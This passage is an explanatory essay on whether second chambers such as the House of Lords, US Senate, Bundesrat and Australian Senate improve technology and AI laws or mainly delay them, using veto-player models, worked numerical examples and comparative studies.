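# Do second chambers improve technology laws or only delay them?

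## What a second chamber does to a bill

A second chamber, or upper house, is the house of a two-house legislature that usually reviews bills after the main elected house has passed them. Examples are the British House of Lords, the US and Australian Senates, and the German Bundesrat. Most countries don't have one. In *Elected Second Chambers and Their Powers*, Meg Russell found 78 two-chamber parliaments among 190 in October 2011, up from 66 in 1999. *Comparing Upper Chambers Across the World*, which Petr Svoren wrote for a member of the Lords, gives 79 for 2024. Large countries and federations are the most likely to have two chambers.

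Defenders of second chambers say the extra stage catches mistakes and makes laws last. Critics say it mostly causes delay, and some add that the delay benefits established companies, which get one more place to stop rules they dislike. These claims can all be partly true of the same bill.

The disagreement matters more for technology than for most subjects, because the technology can change while legislators are still debating the bill. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member governments were still working on the text, and they later added rules for general-purpose models. An extra year does little harm to a bill on land registration, but it might leave an AI bill with definitions of systems that are no longer sold, or give legislators time to find out that the first draft aimed at the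 wrong thing.

### From one chamber to the other

In a parliament of the British type, members of the first chamber debate the principle of a government bill, a committee goes through it clause by clause, and the whole house votes. The government normally wins because it has a majority there, which is how it holds office. The bill then goes to the second chamber, which repeats these steps, often without a government majority.

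A second chamber can accept a bill, and the head of state then signs it. It can amend the bill, which sends it back to the first chamber because both must pass the same text. It can vote the bill down. It can also let the bill run out of time, which is easy to overlook because it leaves no vote on the record. The bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales passed the Commons but fell at the end of the 2024–2026 session after running out of time in the Lords (Matthew England, 2026, *The assisted dying bill*).

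Political scientists call any stage where someone can stop a bill a "veto point". When a bill fails at one, existing law still applies, and for a new technology that is often a set of older laws written for other purposes.

### Symmetry and congruence

The concessions a second chamber can win from the first depend largely on two properties named by the political scientist Arend Lijphart. Symmetry is how close the chambers are to equal legal power, and congruence is how similar they are in membership and party balance. *A new index of bicameralism*, by Mueller, Vatter and Dick, explains that both properties compare the second chamber with the first, and that Lijphart judged congruence from population differences between electoral districts, the voting rules and the importance of parties in practice.

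A second chamber can regularly change or kill a government's bills only if it has strong powers and a different membership from the first. Members of a chamber with full powers but the same party majority as the first have little reason to use those powers. Svoren's example is Italy, where voters have chosen both houses on the same day under the same electoral system. He blames this similarity for gridlock, which is a little odd, since two houses with the same majority ought to agree. Duplicated work seems a more likely result. Where the membership differs but the powers are weak, members can argue, embarrass ministers and win concessions, but they eventually have to give way.

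Lijphart scored countries from 1, for a single chamber, to 4, for two chambers that are nearly equal but differ in make-up. The United States, Germany and Australia got 4. The United Kingdom got 2.5, after he took off half a point because the Lords is a pre-democratic relic. Mueller and colleagues lowered Germany to 3, because they considered the Bundesrat legally weaker than the first chamber, and the United Kingdom to 2.

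They also added a third property, legitimacy, which is how widely people accept the chamber and its role. A country gets one point for how members reach their seats, one for the quality of debate, and one if there has been no serious attempt at abolition or major reform. With those added, the United States reaches 6, Germany and Australia 5, and the United Kingdom 3. The Lords is the only one of the four to earn the point for debate. That is suggestive, but a single expert coded debate quality for all fourteen countries, so the score is only informed opinion.

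Legitimacy explains why some second chambers use less power than the law gives them. Canada's Senate has extensive powers on paper, but Svoren notes that its unelected members rarely use them in full. Members of the House of Lords show the same restraint.

### The rules in the four chambers

| Chamber | Who sits there | What it can block | How a deadlock ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords | About 800 appointed life peers and bishops; no party majority | Bills that start in the Lords, outright; most Commons bills, for about a year | Exchange of texts until both agree; in the last resort, the Parliament Acts |
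| US Senate | 100 senators, two per state, whom voters elect for six years | Any bill | Both houses agree on one text, or the bill dies |
| Bundesrat | Members of the 16 state governments, with 69 votes between them | Consent bills, outright; other bills, until the Bundestag overrides | Mediation Committee, then a final vote |
| Australian Senate | 76 senators, from proportional elections in each state and territory | Any bill, though it cannot amend the main tax and spending bills | Negotiation; in the last resort, an election for both houses and a joint sitting |

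On 10 March 2026, 85 members of the House of Lords held their seats through inherited titles. According to the House of Lords Library, an Act ended their right to sit when the session closed on 29 April. But the government gave 29 of the former hereditary members life peerages. In June 2026, UK Parliament's *Lords membership* page listed 767 members, including 242 Conservatives, 215 Labour members and 154 crossbenchers, who belong to no party. By September, the total on UK Parliament's *Find Members of the House of Lords* page had reached 797. A government with a huge majority in the Commons can still lose any vote in the Lords.

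The Commons can eventually pass most bills without the Lords' consent. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, traces the present rules to the Lords' blocking of the 1909 budget. The Parliament Act of 1911 replaced the Lords' veto over most bills with a power of delay, and a second Act in 1949 shortened the delay to a year. According to the Hansard Society, which studies the British Parliament, the Lords must have failed to pass an identical bill in two successive sessions, by rejecting it, not finishing it, or insisting on amendments that the Commons refuses. A year must also separate the Commons' debate on the bill's principle (its second reading) in the first session from its final Commons vote in the second.

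The delay can be shorter or longer than "about a year". The year is counted from before the bill reaches the Lords, so the peers themselves hold it up for less than a year. But the Commons cannot take up the bill again until a new session opens, and sessions vary in length. The last one ran from July 2024 to April 2026. If the Lords had blocked a bill in that session's first few months, the government would have had to wait well over a year to try again, unless ministers had ended the session early. Governments have very rarely completed the procedure. The last bill to become law that way was the ban on hunting with dogs, in 2004.

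Under the Parliament Acts, the Lords can delay bills dealing only with taxing and spending for just one month, but can still veto any bill to extend the life of a parliament. More important in ordinary times, the Acts do not cover bills that start in the Lords, which Russell puts at around a third of the total. Governments therefore tend to start their less controversial bills there. They can misjudge which bills will be controversial, as with the Data (Use and Access) Bill of 2024, which began in the Lords and became the vehicle for a dispute over AI and copyright.

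The Commons and the Lords settle nearly all disagreements through ping-pong, sending a bill back and forth until both agree on one text, long before the Parliament Acts come into play. If peers insert a clause, MPs can accept it, reject it, or propose a substitute, called an amendment in lieu. Peers can then accept the substitute, propose another, or insist on their own version. If both sides insist without offering an alternative, the bill is lost for that session. Both therefore have a reason to keep offering new wording, and late in a session ministers are usually the ones short of time.

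The Commons claims sole authority over public money, a principle known as financial privilege. It can reject a Lords amendment solely because it would cost the taxpayer something, and by convention the peers do not then insist on it. This rule can cover a clause that requires a regulator to do more work, even if its supporters see it as a matter of rights or safety. Under the Salisbury Convention, the Lords also does not block government bills that the winning party promised in its manifesto. The Hansard Society treats the Salisbury Convention and the Parliament Acts as the only limits on the Lords' formal power to reject a bill or insist on amendments.

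**US Senate.** The Senate has the same power over bills as the House of Representatives, except that tax bills must start in the House. Neither chamber can override the other, so a bill fails if they cannot agree on one text, either informally or through a joint conference committee.

The Senate adds a further hurdle, because senators can debate most bills without limit and ending the debate takes 60 votes out of 100. The Republicans held 53 seats after the November 2024 election, so they needed at least seven senators from the other side to end debate on an ordinary bill. The main way around this is budget reconciliation, a special procedure with a fixed limit on debate, so a simple majority is enough. But senators can strike out any provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose effect is merely incidental to its policy aim. A rule about how companies test AI models would normally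 fail this requirement, so a drafter who wants to use reconciliation has to tie the rule to federal money.

The other shortcut is unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill in minutes, without a recorded vote, if nobody objects. If even one senator objects, the majority leader has to go through the full procedure, which can take up most of a week of floor time for a single bill. One objection is often enough to stop a bill that most senators mildly favour but none thinks urgent.

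Mueller and colleagues, like most scholars, treat the Bundesrat as a second chamber, although Germany's constitution does not formally make it one. Its members are ministers sent by the state governments. Each state has between three and six votes, depending on its population, and must cast them as a block. The party balance therefore shifts whenever a state election changes a state government.

Germany divides bills into consent bills and objection bills. A consent bill fails without the approval of the Bundesrat, the second chamber. Consent bills include constitutional amendments and many bills that affect the states' finances or specify how state authorities administer federal law. For an objection bill, the Bundesrat can only raise an objection, and a majority of all members of the Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, can override it. If two-thirds of the Bundesrat object, the Bundestag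 needs a two-thirds majority to override the objection.

Svoren puts the share of bills that are consent bills at about 60 percent, based on a 2001 classification, while Russell's 2012 article puts it at about half. A constitutional reform in 2006 narrowed the category, so the older figure is probably too high now.

Every decision in the Bundesrat takes 35 of the 69 votes. When coalition partners in a state government disagree about a bill, the state commonly abstains. Abstaining counts as a no on a consent bill, which needs 35 votes to pass, but it helps an objection bill, because objecting also takes 35 votes. The same votes can therefore block a bill or let it through, depending on its legal category.

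The Mediation Committee, with 16 members from each chamber, looks for a compromise when the two disagree, and the Bundestag must vote again on any change the committee proposes. The Bundesrat has already seen most bills by then, because the federal government must send its own bills there for comment before the Bundestag begins work on them, so part of the Bundesrat's influence comes at the start.

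**Australian Senate.** Australians elect their lower house from single-member districts, which favours the two big parties. They elect the Senate by proportional representation, with twelve senators for each state and two for each of the two main territories. Small parties and independents do much better in the Senate, and no government has had a majority there since 2008, so ministers have to find extra votes for almost every contested bill. The Senate cannot introduce money bills and can only request changes to the main ones, but it can reject any bill.

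If the Australian Senate twice refuses a bill, with at least three months between the first refusal and the lower house's second attempt, the prime minister can try to break the deadlock by asking for a double dissolution, an election for every seat in both houses. If the new Senate still refuses the bill, the two houses sit together and vote as one body. Australia has had seven double dissolutions, the latest in 2016, and one joint sitting, in 1974. Few bills are worth using the procedure for, because the government risks losing office. A determined Senate majority therefore has something close to a veto over an ordinary technology bill.

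### What would count as improvement

"Better law" can mean at least two things, and a law can improve in one sense but not the other. One is technical quality, which is how clear a law's definitions are, how workable its duties are and how enforceable its powers are. *Bicameralism* (Bulmer, 2017), a guide for people who write constitutions, lists improving technical quality as one of the standard reasons for having a second chamber, and adds that the intention is usually to leave the principle of the policy alone. Supporters and opponents of a law's aim can agree about its technical quality. For example, even someone who wants labels on "AI-generated content" would find a clause requiring them badly drafted if it didn't settle whether a spell-checked email counts.

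The other is durability, meaning how long a law stays in force without repeal, postponement or major rewriting. Durability is easier to measure because the dates are public, but it is also easier to misread. A law can survive because legislators wrote it well or because its opponents cannot get a repeal through two chambers. Political scientists call the range of policies stuck in this second way the gridlock interval. A law can also drift, which means that its effects change because the world changes while its text does not, so an Act that nobody has amended for ten years may have stopped doing its job in the third year.

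For fast-moving technology, good drafting and durability can conflict. Suppose a bill covers every AI model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Developers can tell from the first day whether the law applies to them, which is good drafting. But if they later achieve the same abilities with a tenth of the computation, the threshold will miss the models that worried the drafters. If the bill included an enabling power, a clause that lets ministers make the detailed rules later, they could move the threshold. That Act would probably last longer, partly because it leaves more decisions to ministers.

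A second chamber improves a bill, by any measure of quality, only if the bill would have turned out worse in a legislature with just the first chamber. Counting amendments does not show this, because ministers themselves propose many of the second chamber's changes and might have proposed them earlier if there had been no later stage. A government may even introduce an unfinished bill because it knows another stage is coming. Svoren gives a reason to think that some corrections do depend on the second chamber, which is that ministers can promise to reconsider a point in the other house without looking weak, whereas giving way in a single chamber would make them look weak.

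Amendment counts can also miss a second chamber's influence. The Dutch upper house can only accept or reject bills, not amend them, and it seldom rejects one. Yet Russell notes that the threat of rejection may lead the government and the lower house to change a bill in advance, and the upper house's own record does not show this influence.

A legislature without a second chamber can still have its bills reviewed. Bulmer points out that a council of legal experts, such as Sweden's, or a stronger committee system can do the technical checking. New Zealand moved to a single chamber in 1950, Denmark in 1953 and Sweden in 1970, so they can be used to study how legislators manage without a second one. The comparison is imperfect because all three are small, unitary, parliamentary states, the type in which single chambers are most common. They are a fair guide for Britain on some points and a poor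 one for the United States.

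## The case that a second chamber makes better law

The classic argument for a second chamber dates from early 1788, when the American states were deciding whether to ratify a constitution that included a Senate. In *The Federalist 62*, a newspaper essay, James Madison argued that large single assemblies give way to "sudden and violent passions" and that their members don't know enough. Most legislators, he wrote, come from private occupations, serve for a short time and have no lasting reason to study the law. He blamed the country's legislative blunders on ignorance more than bad intentions. As evidence, he pointed to the many laws that repealed, explained or amended earlier ones, which he called "monuments of deficient wisdom".

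In *The Federalist 63*, Madison added that the public can make mistakes too, and that a small, steady body could hold up a measure until people had thought again. His example was Athens, whose citizens condemned men to death one day and voted them statues the next. Madison expected the public's considered opinion to win in the end, so he was arguing for a temporary delay.

Madison's conditions were that the second chamber should be smaller than the first, that its members should serve long terms, and that it should differ from the first as much as good working relations allow. The House of Lords meets the condition about terms but clearly fails the one about size.

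His evidence for haste is thin. He gave no examples because, he wrote, "a position that will not be contradicted need not be proved". The political scientist Adam Przeworski (2009) has since contradicted it in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations*, citing research which suggests that single-chamber systems are no more prone to capricious policy than others, with Sweden as an example.

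The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, argues that an excitable chamber is worth keeping even if a calmer one has to correct it, because excitement overcomes inertia and produces ideas that the calmer chamber can then sift. Some creative groups work this way, proposing ideas in one meeting and criticising them in a later one. A government that drafts an AI bill after a scandal might benefit similarly, since without the scandal there might be no bill.

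Madison wanted the chambers to differ, and in the Lords the main difference is that no party has a majority. In the Commons, the government can usually count on a majority before the debate starts. In the Lords, a minister has to persuade some members who take no party's instructions and who may ask why a clause is worded as it is. Being open to persuasion doesn't make these members experts, and opposition peers can still vote on party lines.

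### Two hurdles and two searches

Madison's argument does not make clear how a second vote improves a bill. A second chamber might simply be another hurdle or another search for mistakes.

In *Bicameralism: When Are Two Decisions Better than One?* (1992), the legal scholar Saul Levmore argued that requiring two chambers to agree works much like requiring more than a simple majority in one, but looks less undemocratic. He expected this requirement to reduce government intervention and hasty legislation, and to leave existing law in place more often.

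Przeworski calculated how dividing a legislature into two chambers can block a bill that most members support. If 102 of 200 legislators support a bill, it passes in a single chamber. It also passes if the legislators are split into two houses of 100, with 51 supporters in each. But if the electoral system puts 60 of the supporters in the lower house and 42 in the upper, the bill fails. With supporters divided in that proportion, it would need 122 of them, or 61 percent of all members, to pass both houses. In the US Congress, if 86 percent of a bill's supporters sat in the House, instead of the 81 percent that a random split would give, the bill would need the support of about two-thirds of all members.

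Requiring a broad majority gives some protection against a passing mood, but it does little to ensure good drafting, because legislators can agree overwhelmingly on a badly worded clause. The requirement hinders good bills as well as bad ones. Przeworski objects that it protects whatever law already exists, and the people who profit from that law.

In *An Informational Rationale for Congruent Bicameralism* (2001), the political scientist James Rogers used a game-theoretic model to show that a second chamber can lead to objectively better laws even if its members want the same things as the first chamber's. The two chambers in the model are identical, uncertain about a bill's effects and deliberate separately, so members of the second may learn something that members of the first didn't. Critics had long questioned the use of such a chamber, and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought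 it useless at best.

Rogers traced the idea to James Wilson, who defended having two similar chambers when Pennsylvania was debating whether to give up its single one. Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition* compares it to a company that has two teams work separately on the same problem, expecting them to come up with different ideas. This is the most useful version of the argument that a second chamber improves technical quality, because it doesn't require that chamber to be wiser, calmer or controlled by a different party.

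### The argument and why it suits technology

Put together, the case rests on three premises:

1. First chambers pass bills that contain faults.
2. A second body finds some of the faults that the first missed.
3. Correcting a fault before a bill becomes law costs less than correcting it afterwards.

The opening premise seems to fit technology bills especially well. The drafters of an AI bill have to define terms such as "AI system" or "deploy" with little case law to guide them, while a land registration bill can use words whose meaning courts settled generations ago. Few legislators have built or bought AI systems, the kind of ignorance that worried Madison. Governments may also hurry, because a product can reach millions of people before a department has decided who is responsible for it.

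An appointed chamber could help with the shortage of knowledge. Bulmer describes appointed chambers that exist mainly to review laws and draw their members from experts and retired public figures. Such a chamber might include an engineer who would have had little chance of winning a seat in the first chamber.

Vermeule's conditions for a useful second opinion partly support the case for a second chamber. A second opinion is worth most when the first decision-maker is likely to be wrong, the reviewer makes different mistakes, the stakes are high and delay does little harm. Technology bills plausibly have high stakes and a high risk of error. It is much less clear that the two chambers would make different mistakes, and delay may be harmful.

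### A worked example

Suppose 100 bills each have one serious fault, and a chamber finds a given fault 60 percent of the time. A single chamber corrects 60 bills and leaves 40 faulty.

If a second chamber has the same skill, and is just as likely to spot a fault the first one missed as any other, it finds 24 of the remaining 40 and only 16 become law. That assumption is hopeful, because the faults the first chamber missed are probably harder to see, and members of the second may miss them for the same reasons. If they find only a fifth of the 40, they correct 8 and leave 32.

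The second chamber can also stop a bill that deserved to pass. Suppose it stops one in ten of the 60 sound bills it receives, which is 6 bills.

| Legislature | Sound laws | Faulty laws | Sound bills stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chamber | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Two chambers, second finds 60% of missed faults | 78 | 16 | 6 |
| Two chambers, second finds 20% of missed faults | 62 | 32 | 6 |

The best row depends on how a faulty law compares with no law. If a sound law is worth 1, no law is worth 0 and a faulty law is worth *f*, one chamber produces a total value of 60 + 40*f*. Two chambers produce 78 + 16*f* on the hopeful assumption, which is better when *f* is below 0.75. On the gloomier assumption they produce 62 + 32*f*, which is better only when *f* is below 0.25.

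So a second chamber that finds few new faults is worth having only if faulty laws are nearly useless or do harm. Some do harm, such as a rule meant for chatbots that accidentally bans hearing aids with speech recognition, which would have a negative *f*. But a labelling rule that misses a few kinds of image might have an *f* of 0.8, and then the single chamber does better on both assumptions. The example slightly undervalues second chambers because it counts a stopped bill as worth nothing, when the government might bring it back a year later.

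### Would the second chamber find different faults?

Whether a second chamber finds 60 percent of mistakes or 20 percent depends mostly on how similar the two chambers' mistakes are. Vermeule compares this to medicine, where a second doctor adds little if both doctors learned the same wrong thing in training. Members of both chambers may hear from the same department, the same regulator and the same few companies that understand the product, so both sets of hearings can miss the same problem.

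A second chamber may improve technology laws by adding people who know less but think differently. Vermeule shows that a group can become more accurate by adding less competent members, if their errors run in the opposite direction to those of the existing members. A chamber that includes doctors, trade unionists and bishops could therefore be useful on a facial recognition bill even if none of them could explain how the software works. They would be more likely to ask what happens to someone the software misidentifies. Vermeule says this is only a possibility, because the added ignorance can outweigh the benefit.

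Members of a second chamber may also copy the first. A busy member can reasonably take a large majority in the first chamber as a sign that a bill is good. Przeworski reports a model of Congress in which senators read House majorities this way, and a bill needs the support of about four-fifths of the House to get through the Senate. Copying would be less of a problem if members looked at the evidence behind the vote, but that takes time.

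Some faults are impossible to see when a bill is drafted, as the gap in the EU's AI Act was before ChatGPT came out. That gap became visible with time, so a single chamber that waited two years would have seen it too. Some constitutions build in such a delay by requiring one legislature to pass certain measures twice, in separate sessions.

### Would its members have time to look?

Brown and Garlick argue in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism* that Rogers's model depends on an unstated assumption that each chamber has the resources to check the other's bills. Their example of a legislature without those resources is Utah's. Its members, who had no personal staff, passed an average of 462 bills a year from 2012 to 2021, in sessions of 33 working days. Brown and Garlick estimate that, excluding voting time, the typical successful bill got 4.2 minutes of floor time in the chamber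 where it started and 2.2 minutes in the other.

Utah's two chambers mostly divide the work and trust each other's results. Brown and Garlick call this "parallel bicameralism", and their comparison of 44 states suggests that it is more common where sessions are short. Such a legislature could still scrutinise an AI bill closely if the bill caused a public row, but it probably wouldn't do the same for a dull bill on data standards, which might contain just as many faults.

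Even a well-staffed second chamber can make the first one less careful. According to Vermeule, members of the first chamber might take more care, because they don't want others to expose their mistakes, or less, because they expect others to fix them. Rogers himself, in Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review*, warned that several reviewers can do worse than one when each relies on the rest. He had seen this as a head of department, when documents that many people had reviewed came back with glaring errors.

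In the worked example, one attentive chamber finds 60 percent of faults and misses 40 percent. Two chambers together miss the same share if each finds only about 37 percent, since 0.63 × 0.63 is roughly 0.40. Adding a second chamber therefore makes the law worse if it cuts each chamber's success rate from 60 percent to below 37 percent. That is a large drop, and Rogers thinks such outright failures are occasional.

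### Would it add faults of its own?

Amendments can introduce errors. Under the more pessimistic assumption in the example, the second chamber raises the number of sound laws only from 60 to 62, so two faulty amendments would cancel the gain. Such errors are most likely late in a session, when members of the first chamber have only a few hours to read the amended bill.

Vermeule points out that splitting the difference works for numbers but can produce nonsense for other things. If one chamber wants a fine of 2 percent of turnover and the other wants 4 percent, 3 percent is a sensible compromise. But if one wants to regulate AI models above a certain size and the other wants to regulate AI used in hiring, a compromise that covers only large models used in hiring could satisfy both sets of negotiators and apply to almost nobody.

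### Is it cheaper to correct a law before it passes?

Madison thought a second chamber would improve laws by making them more stable, and his reasons apply well to technology companies. He wrote that no prudent merchant will invest in a new branch of commerce if the law may change before the plans are carried out. He also thought that constant change favours "the moneyed few", who can afford to follow it. If a legal definition changed after a small software firm had rebuilt its product to comply, the cost would hurt that firm more than a large one with a legal department.

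However, people learn things from a law in operation that no committee can tell them beforehand, so a later correction may cost more but be better targeted. Part of the extra cost comes from the second chamber, because the correcting bill must pass both houses too. The easier it is to repair a faulty law, the closer *f* gets to 1 and the less another round of checking can gain.

Madison conceded that the double check on legislation could sometimes be "injurious as well as beneficial". He accepted the risk because he thought American governments passed too many laws too easily.

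## The case that a second chamber mainly delays

Madison thought some delay was worth having, but George Norris, a US senator from Nebraska, argued for years that Americans got little in return for it. In *One Branch Legislature for States Would Improve Results* (1923), he complained that each house of a state legislature could blame the other when a bill failed. Members sometimes passed a bill because they knew the other house would kill it, and their voters saw only that they had voted the right way.

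Norris most disliked conference committees, which settle the differences between two versions of a bill. In *One-House Legislatures* (1938), he wrote that usually three members from each house met in secret and kept no record, and the two houses then had to accept or reject the result as a whole. Any two of the three members from one house could block the bill. He recalled a legislature that went home without passing a measure that majorities in both houses had promised in writing to support. Something similar could easily happen to AI bills. If the two houses pass different rules on labelling synthetic video and the negotiators can't merge them, no law passes, even though nobody has voted against one. The complaint fits Britain less well, because the Commons and the Lords exchange their texts in public.

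Nebraska's voters adopted a single-house legislature in 1934, and it first met in January 1937. By Norris's account, 43 members replaced 133, and their first session was 12 days shorter than the old legislature's 1935 session. They introduced about half as many bills but passed more. The session cost less than three-quarters as much, although each member earned almost twice the old salary. Norris compared only two sessions, and he was not neutral. He acknowledged that people judged the new house by whether it gave them what they wanted.

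Norris relied on the courts, the governor's veto and the voters to check the single house, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *History of the Nebraska Unicameral*. The house's own rules also check it. CSG Midwest's *History of a Unicameral* (2021) lists public hearings on nearly all bills and a five-day wait between a bill's introduction and its passage, which is much shorter than the wait a second chamber usually imposes.

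### Veto players and the gridlock interval

In his book *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued more generally that existing law becomes harder to change as the number of veto players increases and as their views move further apart. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the law.

Suppose every possible AI law lies on a line from 0 to 100, where 0 is the strictest law imaginable and 100 leaves developers alone. Each legislator has a favourite point and prefers laws closer to it. The median member of each chamber, who has half of the other members on either side, matters most because a majority for moving the law in either direction has to include that member. Suppose also that the first chamber's median is at 40 and the second's is at 60.

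Suppose the first chamber prefers a law at 40 and the second prefers one at 60, with lower numbers meaning stricter rules. If the current law is at 50, the second chamber rejects anything stricter and the first rejects anything looser, because the change would move the law further from its preference. The same is true at every point between 40 and 60, a range called the gridlock interval. Cecilia Testa's handbook chapter *Bicameralism* (2019) cites a model in which two chambers can agree only on the existing law, although a single chamber would change it.

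A law outside the interval can move, and the further out it starts, the further it can go. If the law starts at 65, the median member at 60 will accept anything between 55 and 65. If it starts at 80, the same member will accept anything between 40 and 80. The median member at 40 would also accept any of these changes. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) show the same pattern for a president's veto, using a family leave bill as the example of gridlock.

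If having no law is equivalent to a policy at 90, the median members of both chambers would prefer any law between 30 and 90 to no law, so having two chambers need not prevent a country's first AI law. Fixing that law later is harder.

Suppose the chambers agree on a law at 45 that requires safety tests for AI models above a computation threshold. As developers learn to do more with less computation, the law drifts to 58. The first chamber wants to return to 45, but the law is now only 2 points from the second chamber's median, instead of 15, so the second chamber votes no. A single chamber with its median at 40 could reset the law with one vote, and would probably move it to 40.

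If the law had drifted to 75, both chambers would want to change it. The second chamber could offer 60, which the first would prefer to 75, and the law might never return to 45. So legislators may partly repair a law that has failed badly but leave a moderate failure alone. The freeze also benefits whichever side the drift has favoured. A single chamber with its median at 60 would be content with a law at 58.

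The size of the interval depends on the distance between the two medians. If they are at 48 and 52, only four points are frozen, and if they coincide, none are. Two like-minded chambers behave almost as one, and Testa calls the second "at best irrelevant" in this kind of model. In *Does Bicameralism Matter?* (2008), Cutrone and McCarty reviewed the formal arguments and tried to separate the effects of having two chambers from those of features that often accompany them, such as different terms of office and supermajority rules. The US Senate's 60-vote rule is one such feature. If the senator whose vote is needed to end debate is at 70, the frozen range grows from 40–60 to 40–70, but the extra ten points come from the voting rule rather than from having a second chamber.

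*Moderated Parliamentarism, Effective Governments and Legislative Gridlock* (IACL-AIDC Blog, 2021) cites the same two scholars for the view that the benefits of a second chamber also generally require equal powers and different membership. If so, a country can't easily get the benefits without the gridlock. Rogers's model is an exception, because its identical chambers can still learn different things about a bill.

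Italy and Germany both offer some support for the theory. *‘Useless Approvals’. Italian Bicameralism and its Decisional Capacity* looks for the cause of Italy's failed bills in the differences between its two equally powerful houses, which fits the theory better than Svoren's view that their similarity causes gridlock. In Germany, Braeuninger and Koenig (1999) found that by the end of Helmut Kohl's time as chancellor, his government could take the lead only on policies that also benefited the opposition's majority among the states.

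### The pacing problem

The gridlock model predicts whether two chambers will agree to a change, but not how long they will take. Writing on the "pacing problem", the tendency of law to move more slowly than technology, does address time. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and two co-editors used the phrase in the subtitle of a 2011 book about the growing gap between new technologies and their oversight. Regulators and courts can be slow too, so a second chamber is at most part of the problem.

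A made-up example gives a sense of how much a second chamber's delay contributes to an outdated threshold. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, and a bill's threshold was right on the day a minister introduced it. If one chamber takes a year to pass the bill, the threshold is twice as high as it should be when the law begins. If a second chamber takes six more months, it is about 2.8 times as high as it should be. Three years after each law begins, the single-chamber threshold is 16 times as high as it should be, and the two-chamber threshold is about 23 times as high.

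Most of the error in both cases builds up after the bill has passed. Spending six months in a second chamber does less harm than being unable to amend the law later, and members could use those months to correct the number. The delay argument is therefore strongest where the second chamber can also block later amendments, as the US and Australian Senates can. It is weaker for the House of Lords, which can delay most bills but usually can't stop them.

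### Do two chambers slow policy down?

Ezrow, Fenzl and Hellwig (2023), in *Bicameralism and Policy Responsiveness to Public Opinion*, tested whether governments follow changes in what voters want. They measured policy with an index of how generous each country's unemployment insurance, sick pay and pensions were, and opinion with surveys in which people placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right).

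Across 22 countries, generosity rose or fell by an average of 0.52 points a year where the second chamber was weak or absent, and by 0.40 where it was stronger. These averages don't show whether policy moved in the direction voters wanted. A further comparison tested this in 15 European countries with surveys over many years. Where the second chamber was weak or absent, a one-point move to the right by the median voter was followed by a cut of about 0.95 points in generosity the next year. Where it was stronger, there was no effect distinguishable from zero. The pattern was similar for immigration policy.

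Their dividing line was a score of 3 on Lijphart's index, so the United Kingdom, at 2.5, counted with the single-chamber countries. The results are therefore evidence against a second chamber like the Bundesrat but not against one like the Lords. The 15 countries did not include the United States or Australia.

Among countries with two chambers, welfare policies changed less where the chambers had equal powers, by 0.36 points a year compared with 0.53 where they did not. But Ezrow and colleagues found no clear effect from differences in the parties' seat shares between the chambers. This fits poorly with veto-player theory, which predicts that equal powers matter only if the chambers disagree. However, seat shares are a crude measure of disagreement, and the sample contains few countries with strong second chambers.

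Belgium is a better test because it changed its own system. A 1993 reform, which took effect after the 1995 election, cut the Senate's size by 61 percent and left most legislation to the lower house. Before the reform, Ezrow and colleagues found no reliable link between public opinion and welfare policy. Afterwards, a one-point shift in the median voter's position was followed the next year by a change of nearly two points in welfare generosity, in the direction voters had moved. They also built a "synthetic Belgium", a weighted mix of similar countries that had not made the reform, and found no such change there. Belgium was also moving powers to its regions in the same period, and the study has only 33 yearly observations, but the timing fits the theory well.

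Many people have had opinions on welfare for decades, but few voters have a settled view on how to define a general-purpose AI model. These results are therefore better evidence of whether a country will regulate AI when the public wants it to than of how quickly it will fix a definition.

Vatter reached harsher conclusions in an older study, *Bicameralism and Policy Performance* (2005), which compared the member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, from 1971 to 1996. He found that two-chamber systems significantly restrained government intervention and the growth of the welfare state, and strongly obstructed economic and financial reforms. He found only one of the advantages predicted by classical theory, which was more seats for small and thinly populated areas. Two chambers did not make political systems more stable or improve economic performance.

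Vatter later weakened part of this finding in a study with Mueller and colleagues, which compared 29 OECD countries using the index that adds legitimacy to power and membership. Government spending was lower by about 1.5 percent of GDP for each extra point of second-chamber strength, but they found no significant link to the number of economic reforms that countries enacted by law between 1973 and 2013. The estimate for reforms was negative, but its standard error was almost as large. They suggest that conservative second chambers might support market liberalisation, which the database counts as reform, while obstructing other changes, so the two effects may cancel out. A correlation across 29 countries can't settle what effect second chambers have, and federal countries, which often have strong second chambers, may prefer smaller central governments anyway.

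A second chamber can increase the number of laws passed. Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* points out that the total depends on how many bills each house starts and how many of the other's it accepts, and a second house can start bills too. Georgia, Pennsylvania and Vermont all passed more laws on average after they added a second chamber, although the rise in Georgia was not statistically significant. But Nebraska passed more with one house, as Norris said. Four states over 150 years are weak evidence, but they suggest that critics should ask how far policy can move rather than count laws.

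Other research links having more veto players to slower change in taxes, budgets and labour law. Testa warns that this evidence is indirect, because these studies count any institution that can block a bill. She also notes that delay can give lobbies more influence, since legislators are short of time.

In Brown and Garlick's comparison of American states, the second chambers best equipped to find mistakes also stopped more bills. We would expect this if they were doing their job, but it means the extra scrutiny is hard to get without some blocking.

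### When delay helps

Legislators can pass a law too early. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to control but its harms are hard to foresee, and that by the time the harms are obvious, the technology is hard to change. A second chamber gives legislators more time to learn, but the technology spreads in the meantime. The length of the delay depends on the parliamentary timetable and the party balance, not on when better evidence will arrive. Members of a single chamber who want more evidence can postpone their own bill or pass it with an expiry date.

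*Rational Gridlock* (Baker and Gilbert, 2025) offers a stronger defence of gridlock that doesn't depend on learning anything. In the paper's model, advocates propose reforms and want to move the law as far as they can. Voters do best when two institutions must both agree to a reform, and those institutions differ from each other and from the median voter. The institutions block some reforms that the median voter wants, but they force advocates to make more moderate proposals.

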